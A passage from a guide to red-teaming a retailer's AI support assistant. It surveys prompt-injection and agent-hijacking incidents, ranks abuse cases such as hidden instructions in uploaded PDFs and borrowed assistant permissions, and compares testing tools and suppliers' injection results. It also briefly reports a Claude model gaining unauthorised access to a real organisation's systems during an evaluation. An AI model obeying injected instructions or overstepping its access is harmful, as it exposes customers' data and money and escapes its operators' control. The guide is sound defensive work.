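Researchers have made most of the disclosures since July 2026, and several concern products much like the retailer's. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that the firm Rein Security found an attacker could get past the security controls of a major retailer's assistant by exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. Rein didn't name the retailer. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots, including ones that could send a phishing email from the company's own address.

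Employees can misuse an assistant too. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports on a month of red-teaming two assistants in Slack, the workplace messaging service, one that handled IT and security requests and one that helped developers. Both acted with the broad permissions of their own accounts, not those of the person asking, so a junior employee might use the assistant to get what the company's other systems would refuse them. To test for this, a tester can make the same request from a junior account and a senior one and compare what the assistant does.

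An attack on one AI feature can also compromise others. In October, ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarised research by the security firm Zenity on an Amazon platform that companies use to run AI agents. By injecting instructions into one public agent, the researchers could take over every other agent in the same account and region. They could read private conversations and steal stored credentials, largely because the platform's default permissions were too broad. A company could have tested its public support agent carefully and still missed the risk to its internal agents, unless the testers had also checked what else the agent's account could reach.

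Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to push visiting AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The discovery shows that people are attempting this attack, but not that any agent has paid.

Alibaba Cloud, a large, established business, had been sending other people's AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer and for the agent's operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the company described this as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop. A team whose feature browses the web therefore can't limit its tests to sites that look criminal. It can set up an ordinary-looking page that asks for a dummy local file, send the agent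 there on a routine task and check whether the file leaves the computer.

### The cases by attacker, route and harm

| Case | Who did it | Route | Harm | Test that looks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealer, 2023 | A prankster | Chat message that displaced the developer's instructions | Ridicule | Try to get a promise the company wouldn't honour |
| DPD, 2024 | An annoyed customer | Chat message that got past the limits on language | Ridicule | Try to get offensive text, and repeat after updates |
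| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers | Instructions in an email | Exposure of company data, with no known theft | Plant a false secret and watch the outgoing traffic |
| Cline, 2026 | An unidentified outsider | Instructions in a public issue | An unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads | Plant a harmless instruction and trace what the machine can reach |
| Instagram, 2026 | Account thieves | A plain request, plus a missing check in the code | About 20,000 accounts exposed to takeover | Ask for another account's reset link |
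| Alibaba Cloud, 2026 | An established company | Prompts sent to visiting agents | Requests for users' local data | Send the agent to a page that asks for a dummy file |
| Air Canada, 2022 | Nobody | An ordinary question | Wrong advice and a C$812 award | Compare the answer with the policy |

The harm an attack did depended more on what the feature could do than on how ingenious the attack was. EchoLeak combined several bypasses and has no known victim, while the Instagram thieves reached thousands of accounts simply by asking. The car dealer's chatbot could only produce text, but Instagram's assistant could trigger a password reset and Cline's could run commands. Even if nobody ever gets the retailer's assistant to swear, its refund tool puts it in the same group as Instagram's and Cline's.

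### What incident reports leave out

Companies' accounts of an incident can differ from journalists'. Meta said the Instagram thieves could log in only where the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, a second check at login. Tangermann reported that they could pass that check too, and that the weakness had existed for several months. The total is also uncertain. Whittaker gives 20,225 as a minimum, but Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 people in the state was a maximum, because some of the resets may have been genuine. The same reasoning would make the national figure a maximum too.

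A company's statement that nobody took any data also depends on what the company could see. Microsoft's firm denial about EchoLeak is a stronger claim than Meta's statement that it was "unaware" of what the thieves had accessed.

Demonstrations have a different weakness, which is that they may not reflect the deployed system. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes how, in 2025, Zenity's researchers built a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built on Microsoft's tools. They connected the replica to a test database and got it to reveal complete customer records. This proved that an agent built that way could leak data, but not that McKinsey's own agent would, since the real one may have had tighter permissions or staff who would notice a strange conversation. Zenity also sells security for such agents, so it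 has a reason to publish alarming results.

But demonstrations can also understate the danger, because a responsible researcher stops before doing harm. Khan tested a copy of Cline's project, and someone less scrupulous then showed that an attacker could use the same flaw to reach users' computers.

Readers also can't tell from these reports how common abuse is, because companies seldom publish the number of failed attempts and a feature that nobody has attacked doesn't make the news. Counts of "AI incidents" can also mix abuse with accidents. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) quotes an executive at Bugcrowd, a firm that organises paid searches for security flaws, who predicts that "you're going to start to see agents getting hacked, not people". Axios points out that many of the recent cases at AI labs involved agents acting in unintended ways, not attacks on them.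 Those cases are more like Air Canada's than Cline's.

The publicly known cases came out because someone had a reason to disclose them. Bakke and Beauchamp posted their own screenshots, Meta was writing to state attorneys general about personal data, and researchers build reputations on what they publish. A customer who talks an assistant into an undeserved £40 refund has good reason to keep quiet. The retailer may never notice, or may record the loss as ordinary refund fraud. The abuse a retailer has most cause to expect is therefore among the least likely to be reported publicly.

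## Deciding what to test

The retailer's team can't try every way of misusing its support assistant, so it has to decide beforehand which harms to test for. It can map what the assistant has access to, list the harms that matter, work back from each harm to the people and routes that could cause it, and rank the resulting scenarios. It then needs rules to keep the tests themselves from doing damage.

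Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest published accounts of this work. It draws on more than 80 operations by the company's AI red team, which had covered over 100 products by October 2024. The products included bare models, complete assistants and plug-ins. When the team was set up in 2018, it mostly looked for ordinary security flaws and tried to fool older kinds of machine-learning model. It now also tests for harmful content, and leaves repairs to the teams that build the products. A small company can't match that scale, but it can follow most of the advice on choosing targets at no cost.

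### Mapping what the assistant can read, say and do

The retailer's map could fit on one page.

| | At the retailer | What the team needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Chat messages, uploaded files, policy pages and order records, including delivery instructions that customers typed | Who can write or change each of these? |
| Says | Replies in the chat | Can a reply contain a link, and who else can read it? |
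| Does | Looks up orders and pays refunds of up to £50 | Which orders can it open, where can the money go, and which limits does ordinary code enforce? |

The answers may remove a worry before testing starts. If the refund tool can pay only the card used for the order, a thief can't redirect someone else's refund, and the team only needs to check quickly that the rule holds.

Like David C, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that if a model receives text from people the company doesn't trust, any private information it also receives could appear in the output. Suppose the retailer's look-up tool returns the whole order record, including the customer's address and phone number, when the assistant needs only the item, the price and the delivery date. The team can limit the tool to those three fields straight away, without first proving that an attacker could extract the rest.

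The map should include the ordinary software around the model. One of Microsoft's case studies concerns an AI product that processed video using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media-processing program. An attacker could gain unauthorised access by uploading a malicious video that made the product's server send requests to internal systems, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The flaw was unrelated to the language model. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The retailer's equivalent is the program that extracts text from uploaded PDFs, which a team could easily leave off the map if it thinks of its feature as "the chatbot".

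The model's abilities also affect the choice of tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that small models often can't read text in a standard computer encoding, so attacking them with encoded instructions is rarely useful. Larger models can read it, and their skill at following instructions may also make them easier to jailbreak. Most models that companies now buy for customer service are probably capable enough to be attacked this way, so the retailer should try an attack once before deciding that the model is too weak for it to work.

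### Listing the harms that matter

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe each finding under five headings. The table applies these headings to their example, an assistant that summarises email, and to the retailer.

| Heading | Meaning | Email assistant | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The whole product under test | An assistant that summarises a user's email | The support assistant with its files and tools |
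| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer | A dishonest customer |
| Techniques | The stages, methods and exact steps of the attack | Hidden instructions in an email | A false story, which the customer changes after each refusal |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model's difficulty in telling instructions from data | A refund tool with no access to the customer's earlier claims |
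| Impact | What happens as a result | The user follows a malicious link | The retailer pays for goods that arrived safely |

One attack may combine several techniques and weaknesses, and one weakness may need more than one repair. Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start there because this makes them more likely to find problems that matter in real use. For example, one company might use a model to help customers write stories, while another uses the same model to summarise patients' records. A trick that makes the model invent things would hardly matter to the first company but could injure someone at the second.

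IMDA offers two ways to draw up the list. A team can start from a comprehensive framework of AI risks and discard whatever doesn't apply, which is reassuring when the stakes are high. Or it can start from what matters to the company and the people the product affects, which is quicker but may mean the team has to justify its choices afterwards. The retailer should probably use the second approach, then check the result for gaps against a published list, such as OWASP's.

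A simple approach, suggested by IMDA, is to list the product's common uses, check which of five risks apply to each, and keep those that are material. The five risks are inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A risk is usually material if a bad output could damage the company's reputation, break the law, or affect people's safety or prospects in life.

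This list needs some adjustment for abuse testing. Adversarial prompts are a route to harm, not a harm. The list also omits the loss of money through a tool, because IMDA wrote the kit mainly for applications that produce text. A team that worked only from these five headings could file refund fraud under "adversarial prompts" and test whether the assistant resists known tricks, without checking whether money left the account.

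IMDA's worked example is a chatbot that summarises medical histories and advises on how urgently patients need care. IMDA treats data leaks and hostile prompts as lesser concerns because only staff use the chatbot. That may understate the risks, since the month of testing on two Slack assistants found that junior employees could borrow an assistant's permissions. But IMDA also recommends a small set of basic tests for risks that a team considers immaterial, which would catch the worst mistakes in ranking the risks.

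The list should also fit the company. Goh and colleagues give the example of an aerospace parts maker, which may not worry about hateful content but can't tolerate a wrong technical figure. They say the priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot. Their own agency made political content a separate category because a government chatbot that seems to take sides damages trust in the public service. They recommend asking legal, product, technical and compliance staff to check the list, and dividing a category only when the parts need different remedies. At the retailer, the most useful person to ask may be whoever handles disputed refunds by hand, who already knows which lies customers tell.

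#### A start-up's short list

CREX is a start-up whose software turns hotels' invoices, purchase records and electricity bills into carbon emissions reports. It had no systematic way of identifying AI risks until it joined a mentoring programme connected with Meta's Llama models. IMDA's *Team CREX* describes how the company considered what its product was for and who would use it, and identified three main concerns: the software might invent emission figures, users might try to manipulate a report (for instance by asking for zero emissions), and customers might get access to one another's data.

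CREX focused mostly on invented figures, because it sells accurate emissions data. It tied the model's answers to a database of verified emission factors and had people check the results. It also examined its product from a malicious user's point of view. At the time of IMDA's account, CREX was not yet formally tracking how often the system made up figures, so its evidence of improvement was mostly the team's own impression.

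The ranking makes sense for the product as a whole, but an abuse tester would change it. Invented figures can appear without any misuse, and comparing reports with known data will find them. The request for zero emissions comes from a paying customer who has a reason to want a flattering number and controls the input documents. CREX also expects other AI systems to use its reports to rank hotels, so a false figure could spread well beyond the report. Manipulation by the hotel therefore belongs at the top of CREX's abuse list, followed closely by access to other customers' data.

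### Working back to people and routes

Once the team has listed the harms, it can ask how each one could happen. Suppose the retailer starts with "we refund goods that arrived safely". The model calls the refund tool when its input suggests that the goods were damaged or missing. A dishonest customer writes the chat messages and can alter the PDF, so the team already has two routes to test. It finds a third by asking what happens if the customer claims twice.

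The people on the list need not be skilled. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as sophisticated "gradient-based" attacks, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks use access to a model's internals to calculate an input that will produce the output an attacker wants. They need a lot of computing power and more access than most commercial products give. Bullwinkel and colleagues quote a saying from earlier research, "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". The earlier researchers had examined 100 web pages that got past a machine-learning phishing detector, and found simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

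In one of Microsoft's own cases, a model that could read images usually refused harmful requests in plain text but often complied when testers put the instructions in a picture. In another, testers used handwritten prompt injections in stages, first to discover a product's internal functions, then to generate code that called them, and finally to extract users' private data. This combination of simple steps into a complex plan worked because the testers were attacking the whole product.

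This evidence comes from experience, not a controlled comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often each type of technique succeeded, and the operations they describe predate the current models. Still, it fits the Instagram case, in which thieves simply asked for other people's reset links. The retailer has good reason to begin with what an annoyed or dishonest customer could do from a phone before considering patient, technically skilled attackers.

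Bullwinkel and colleagues also borrow from security economics the idea that defenders should try to make an attack cost more than it yields. This idea helps testers separate realistic attackers from imaginary ones. An expert is unlikely to spend a week trying to get one £50 refund, but might spend a week on a method that works for thousands of refunds, or on getting into a database of customers' addresses.

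Microsoft's scheme includes users who mean no harm. The red team has also imitated users in distress, including someone who had lost a relative and someone who spoke of self-harm, to see how chatbots replied. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who tried to elicit it. The retailer should test such messages too, but in its functional suite, with its other benign tests.

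### Ranking by severity and likelihood

IMDA lists factors that make a failure more serious and factors that make it more likely. The last column applies them to the retailer.

| Factor | What raises the risk | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | | |
| Stakes | Effects on health, safety or life opportunities, or topics such as suicide and abuse | Low for most requests |
| People affected | Harm to people who aren't users, or to vulnerable groups | Customers who have never opened the chat are in the order database |
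| Setting | Use by the public | Anyone can open the chat |
| Connected systems | Links through which a successful attack can spread | Orders and payments |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Human oversight | Automatic actions without review | Nobody reviews refunds of up to £50 |
| Volume | More output than people can check properly | Staff can't read every chat |
| Supplier's testing | Poor results for the underlying model | Depends on the model |
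| Fine-tuning | Further training that weakens the model's safeguards | None |
| Open-ended input | Freedom to enter anything | Free text and uploaded files |
| Complexity | Ambiguous requests or several steps of reasoning | Moderate, since damage claims can be ambiguous |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on more examples, often a company's own. The table includes it because earlier research, cited by Goh and colleagues, found that it can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples are harmless.

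Most of these factors describe the product, so they have nearly the same value for every abuse case on the retailer's list. They help the team decide whether the support assistant needs more testing than, say, a tool that drafts product descriptions. To rank refund fraud against a data leak, the team must also consider what the attacker would gain, how much skill and preparation the attack needs, and how likely the attacker is to get caught. An assistant that works only for logged-in customers is less attractive to abuse than one that people can use anonymously.

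### What the supplier has already tested

Model suppliers publish their own test results in documents usually called system cards, which cover much that the retailer couldn't test well itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, includes evaluations related to biological weapons, cyberattacks, child safety and influence campaigns. The retailer doesn't need to repeat that work, although it might try a few obviously unacceptable requests to check that its own instructions haven't weakened the model's refusals.

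Suppliers vary a good deal in how much they publish about prompt injection. After Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, VentureBeat compared what four companies had disclosed. Anthropic gave results for four settings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered one setting, with a single score against known attacks. Meta gave results on the public AgentDojo benchmark, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since given separate figures for direct and hidden attacks on GPT-5.6.

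Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has some of the most detailed figures. The results below are for indirect prompt injections against the model with extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Test | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
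| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browsing the web | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

Counting successes by attempt and by scenario can give very different impressions. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), but those successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). An attacker who needs to succeed only once would care more about the scenario count.

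Anthropic also compared models from several developers on the Gray Swan test in which 15 attempts gave an attacker a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. Gray Swan built the test with government institutes and AI companies. It has 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. With 15 attempts, the chance of success was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable version from the same family as Sol. A company that switches versions to save money should therefore look up the figure for the new version.

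Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the test conditions don't seem to favour it. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. The results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable with the rest, because that model was a target in the competition that produced the attacks.

#### Why the score doesn't carry over

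Claude Mythos 5, like Opus 4.6, resisted attacks much better in some settings than in others. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts succeeded in coding and 29.7% in web browsing. The attackers and scenarios also differed, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. But a buyer who had seen only the coding figure could not have predicted the web browsing figure from it.

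The safeguards matter as much as the model. With Anthropic's strongest set switched on, no browsing attack succeeded against Mythos 5 either. Some of these safeguards inspect material before the model acts on it, and others block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic runs them in its own products, but the retailer has built its own software around the model, so it needs to find out which of them, if any, cover that software.

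Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life in one respect, because the attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how a product works, and repeated attempts may give them away. That is a fair point for a company's internal tools, but the retailer's assistant is open to the public, so anyone can practise on it, and repeated attempts are risky only if somebody at the retailer is watching for them.

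Resistance to injected instructions is also a poor guide to how a model treats a user with bad intentions. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection evaluation in its card. But in tests of the model as an agent, without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The scores in these cards also don't measure how easily the assistant believes a lie, such as a customer's false claim that a kettle arrived cracked. That claim contains no injected instructions, and the customer's request doesn't look malicious.

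If the published figures show that the model does well against an abuse case, such as hidden text in files, that can justify moving the case down the list but not removing it, because the supplier has never seen the retailer's files, tools or refund rules.

### The retailer's abuse cases

To rank its cases, the retailer's team can score each one from 1 to 3 for severity and for likelihood, then multiply the two scores. Severity is 3 if the attack harms people outside the company or does damage nobody can undo, 2 if it costs the retailer money it can absorb, and 1 if it causes embarrassment or a small bill. Likelihood is 3 if anyone could try the attack in ordinary words and many people would have a reason to, 2 if it needs some preparation or a particular gap in the product, and 1 if it needs specialist skill or unwitting help from someone else. If two cases tie, the more severe one goes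 first.

| Rank | Abuse case | Route | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger obtains other customers' addresses and order histories | Chat messages that lead the look-up tool to open someone else's order | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | A dishonest customer gets a refund for goods that arrived safely | False stories in the chat, with changes after each refusal | 2 | 3 | 6 |
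| 3 | A customer collects more than £50 without human approval | Several small claims on one order | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | A dishonest customer gets a refund that the policy forbids | Hidden instructions in the customer's own PDF | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | An intruder reaches the retailer's internal systems | A malicious file that exploits the program that opens uploads | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | A fraudster sends an honest customer to a fake payment page | Hidden instructions in a document that the honest customer uploads | 3 | 1 | 3 |
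| 7 | A prankster publishes an offensive reply or an absurd promise | Chat messages that displace the retailer's instructions | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | An outsider uses the assistant for unrelated work at the retailer's expense | Automated messages to the chat | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The dishonest customer appears three times because each route needs a different remedy. A better policy prompt might help with false stories, and a running total in the payment software would stop the series of small claims, but neither would deal with hidden text in a PDF.

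A rough estimate can settle an argument about severity. Suppose 20,000 customers use the assistant each month, and one in 200 successfully makes a false claim, worth £40 on average. Those 100 claims would cost the business £4,000 a month, which is bearable. If a trick spread online and the number of false claims rose tenfold, the cost would be £40,000 a month, and the team might want to raise the severity score to 3.

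The scores are only labels for judgements. A severity of 3 isn't three times as bad as a severity of 1, and multiplying the scores gives a break-in to the retailer's internal systems the same result as a rude poem. Breaking ties by severity fixes the order in this table, but wouldn't help if the poem scored slightly higher. The team should read the finished ranking and overrule it wherever it looks wrong. Two people can also score the cases separately and then discuss their differences, which often come from facts only one of them knows.

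For example, the developer who wrote the look-up tool may know that ordinary code restricts it to the logged-in customer's orders. That would lower the first case's likelihood score to 1 and move it below the refund cases. The team should still try it once with two accounts, since the test takes minutes and Instagram's tool was also supposed to have such a check.

Before testing starts, the team should define for each case a result that everyone would recognise as a success for the attacker. For the first case, it could be any detail from one customer's order appearing in another customer's chat. The team should also write down what it has left out and why. For example, it might leave out weapons because the supplier tests for them, and wrong return deadlines because the functional suite covers them.

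A ranked list focuses testing on risks the team has already thought of. IMDA distinguishes targeted red-teaming, which covers known risks systematically, from open-ended red-teaming, which looks for unknown ones. The retailer could reserve perhaps a fifth of its testing time for open-ended work, in which testers follow up anything that looks odd.

### The rules of the exercise

The testers will be trying to obtain money and private data from a working business, so they need written permission from someone with authority over the systems. It should list the testers, systems, dates and prohibited actions, and include the phone number of somebody who can stop the exercise. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and informal approval from a colleague is weak evidence of authorisation. The retailer can't give permission on behalf of its payment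 processor or courier, so the team must ask those companies separately or replace their services with dummy versions.

The model usually runs on the supplier's computers, so the hostile messages go there too. The supplier's terms may restrict attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and its monitoring may flag an account that makes many of them. The team should read the terms before it starts and get a written answer to anything unclear. It should also test through a separate account, so that the shop's customers can still use the assistant if the supplier suspends the test account.

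The safest place to test is a copy of the product that has the same model, instructions, tools and permissions, but with payments in a test mode that moves no money. If the copy's permissions are looser than the real product's, the team may find problems that customers could never cause, and if they are tighter, the team may miss real ones. The copy also needs to be properly cut off from other systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

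The customers in the copy's database should be invented. Each can have an unusual name and address, so that a tester who sees either in the wrong chat knows at once where it came from. The testers need at least two customer accounts to check whether one account can access the other's orders. The instructions in their doctored files should be harmless, such as a request to include a particular nonsense word in the reply, until they need to show that the same method can trigger a refund in test mode.

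Sometimes a team has to check the live product as well, because the copy can't reproduce everything. On the live product, testers should stop at the first proof of a flaw. A tester who sees one real customer's address, for example, should report it without opening a second record. A refund test on the live system needs the team's own order, a small amount and a finance colleague who knows to expect it.

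Some tests are unpleasant to carry out. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red-teamers may see far more disturbing material than other people do, and say that they need ways to step back and mental health support. IMDA suggests limiting testers' time with such material, setting up support networks and adapting the arrangements to the people involved. Most of the retailer's cases involve only lies about kettles, but the search for offensive replies can be more disturbing. Anyone who doesn't want to spend an afternoon trying to get racist abuse out of a chatbot should be able to take the refund cases instead, without explaining why.

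## Running the tests with a small team

The retailer now has a ranked list of abuse cases, which a small team can work through. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a trial in which the foundation paired 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Most of the firms used a few hundred test cases. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Two people working full time can do about 75 hours in a week.

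The trial is one of the best public sources on how much work these tests involve, but it gives little information about how often attacks succeeded, because the organisers did not ask to see the results and the participants published very few figures.

### Choosing the testers

The retailer's own staff cost the least and already know its refund rules, but a developer who missed a possible abuse when building the refund tool may miss it again when testing, and a manager who has promised a launch date may not want to hear about problems. Outside testers have no stake in the launch and have practised on other products. *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, put the 2025 price at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack, including the infrastructure and interfaces around the model.

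A quote may not cover the full cost of a test. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) describes a two-week test of a manufacturer's internal chatbot. The price depended on the number of threats and the amount of customisation, and the manufacturer paid separately for the text its own model generated during the test.

Hiring a firm also takes up staff time. When PRISM Eval tested Changi Airport's chatbot in Singapore, the airport's team spent about 50 hours preparing the environment, supporting the tests and writing them up, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025). The chatbot's developer spent about another week building a connection for the testing tool. PRISM Eval's staff also spent about 50 hours.

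A company that doesn't mind publicity could also apply to the Singapore trial, which became a permanent programme in July 2025, according to the OECD. It matches companies with specialist testers for up to three months, and each project ends in a published case study or report. Applicants have to offer something the organisers haven't seen before, which might exclude an ordinary support chatbot.

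Whether to use domain experts or security testers depends on the abuse case. IMDA recommends technical people for adversarial testing, subject experts for targeted tests of particular harms, and both for open-ended exploration. A later IMDA exercise suggests that technical skill is sometimes unnecessary. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications, and that simple techniques worked on the weakly protected ones.

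The person who handles the retailer's disputed refunds knows how customers lie, but may not know how to hide text in a PDF or spot that the look-up tool has opened the wrong record. A developer can do both, but may not be able to make a false refund claim convincing. If the retailer can spare only two people, it should choose one of each, preferably a developer who did not build the assistant.

### Preparing the copy

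The test copy needs fixed contents as well as invented customers and dummy payments. Guardrails AI, the second firm to test Changi's chatbot, worked on a copy with a snapshot of the chatbot's knowledge base, so every test drew on the same information. The retailer should likewise keep the model version, system prompt and policy pages unchanged for the week.

It should also save a clean copy of the order database and restore it between attempts. After one fraudulent refund, the order record shows that the retailer has already paid, so a second attempt on the same order is a different test.

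Automated tools usually reach the copy through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Setting up this connection can take longer than the testing. In another case from the trial, the testing firm AIDX tested a customer-service chatbot from the Malaysian market. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) lists three days for discussion and fixing the connection, and one day for running the main tests.

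The API connection used for testing must send each message through the same filters and tools as the customers' chat, or the team will be testing something its customers never use. The team should also try a few attacks in the real chat window, because the API returns plain text and won't show whether the window turns a malicious address into a clickable link.

High-volume testing can trigger the product's defences. In the manufacturer's case, automated tests exceeded the request limit and temporarily shut down the chatbot's API. The testing firm sensibly concluded that testers should slow their traffic or arrange an exemption beforehand. But the shutdown was arguably a finding too, since an attacker who can send that many requests might also be able to take the chatbot offline. Changi Airport temporarily raised its limits for testing. If the retailer does the same, it should test the normal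 limits separately, because they help protect against repeated attempts.

Forrester recommends testing prototypes as well as finished products, since prototypes can reveal serious flaws early. But testing a prototype without the refund tool can't show whether anyone could steal money, so the retailer would still need to test the complete assistant before launch.

### Exploring by hand

The team tests by hand first because it doesn't yet know how the assistant reacts. The refund specialist can begin with an honest claim for a broken kettle and note which facts the assistant asks for. The specialist then makes a false claim and changes one detail at a time to see which changes turn a refusal into a payment. Meanwhile the developer reads the tool calls, because the specialist can't tell from the chat whether the assistant called the refund tool before saying no.

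The team could first make one targeted pass through its ranked list, giving every case a fair share of the time, and then use the hours reserved for open-ended testing. It can also change the order as it learns. Guardrails AI changed its priorities partway through the Changi tests after noticing recurring patterns in the conversations.

A single refusal isn't enough to close a case. In IMDA's 2026 exercise, the same prompt could get a refusal on one occasion and the protected data on another. The specialist can't retype every message ten times, but can mark the most promising ones for the developer to repeat automatically.

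The team should also test in more than one language. One participant in IMDA's exercise needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract data from an application in English, but got it immediately with a simple question in Khmer. That is only one comparison, but in over 800 tests per language on the manufacturer's chatbot, attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in Chinese as in English. The chatbot used a small model, and the gap may be narrower on a leading one. Even so, the retailer should try a few languages its shop doesn't serve, because an attacker can write in any language the model understands.

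### What scanners can and cannot do

A scanner is a program that sends many prepared or generated attacks to an application and marks the replies. *What do you mean by AI testing...?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, divides a scan into three phases. The scanner first creates attacks, preferably from some of the team's own sample questions. It then sends them to the application and analyses the replies, using fixed rules or another language model. Finally, it reports the combined results. The post recommends marking the replies with a different model from the one being tested.

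Four free, open-source tools appear often in guidance for developers. NVIDIA's garak has more than 190 probes, each of which looks for a particular weakness. PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team, is a set of components for programmers building their own tests. Promptfoo generates attacks and also compares prompts and models. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo and continue the open-source project. Project Moonshot, from AI Verify Foundation, will gradually include the tests that IMDA recommends.

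| Tool | What it is for | What it needs | What it misses at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | A broad check for known weaknesses in a model or a complete application | A connection, and a choice of probes and detectors (the checks that decide whether a reply is a failure) | Refund rules and the payment record, unless the team adds its own checks |
| PyRIT | Custom attacks, including ones that develop over a conversation | Someone who can program in Python, and often a second model to write attacks or mark replies | Any goal the team has not defined |
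| Promptfoo | Attacks suited to a described application, and comparisons between versions | A description of the application and a connection to it | Details missing from the description, such as refunds split across two orders |
| Project Moonshot | Published benchmarks and red-teaming in one toolkit | A connection, a dataset and a suitable way of marking it | Leaks of the retailer's own data, which a general benchmark cannot cover |

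For a first scan, garak is probably the easiest choice. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is an introduction for a team that has just launched an internal chatbot and wants to test its model on hardware it already owns. PyRIT makes more sense once hand testing has found an attack that needs several steps. Promptfoo is useful for a team that also wants to compare versions of its system prompt, but Sacra, an investor-research firm, reports that the free version limits the number of red-team probes. Sacra also says that Promptfoo's main tests run on the user's own computer, but if the model runs on a supplier's servers, the attacks still go there.

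Project Moonshot is most useful to a company that wants a common reference point. By January 2026 it included an established benchmark for harmful content and another for prompt injection, and IMDA was still developing several others for Singapore and its neighbours. IMDA says tests for data leaks depend on which data an application can access, so the retailer would have to write its own tests for the top case on its list.

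All four tools make it easy to test only the model and overlook the product built on it. The typical workflow in NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning*, the documentation for a service that runs garak, starts with specifying the model to test. A small team that follows such instructions literally could spend a day attacking the supplier's bare model, without the retailer's files, filters or refund tool. The report would look thorough but mostly repeat work that the supplier has done better.

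The retailer should run the scanner on the complete assistant and save the payment log for the same period. A scanner that reads only the replies can miss a refund, or mark an odd reply as a failure when no money moved and no data leaked. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the passes and the failures, and can use the log to settle many of the disagreements about them.

Even a scan of the whole product needs questions relevant to the product's use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, whose attack success rate can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking. Similarly, if a support assistant refuses 500 requests for malicious software, the team still doesn't know how it handles refunds.

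### How three products combined people and automation

Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red-teaming as slow, expensive and hard to repeat often. They see automation as a way to cover more ground consistently, and favour combining it with human judgement. Three products in the Singapore trial were tested with different combinations of the two. The first, CheckMate, is a volunteer-run service. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the British firm Advai tested it.

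| | CheckMate | Fourtitude | Changi Airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A service that checks suspicious messages sent to it on WhatsApp | A customer-service chatbot for companies and public bodies | A chatbot for travellers' questions |
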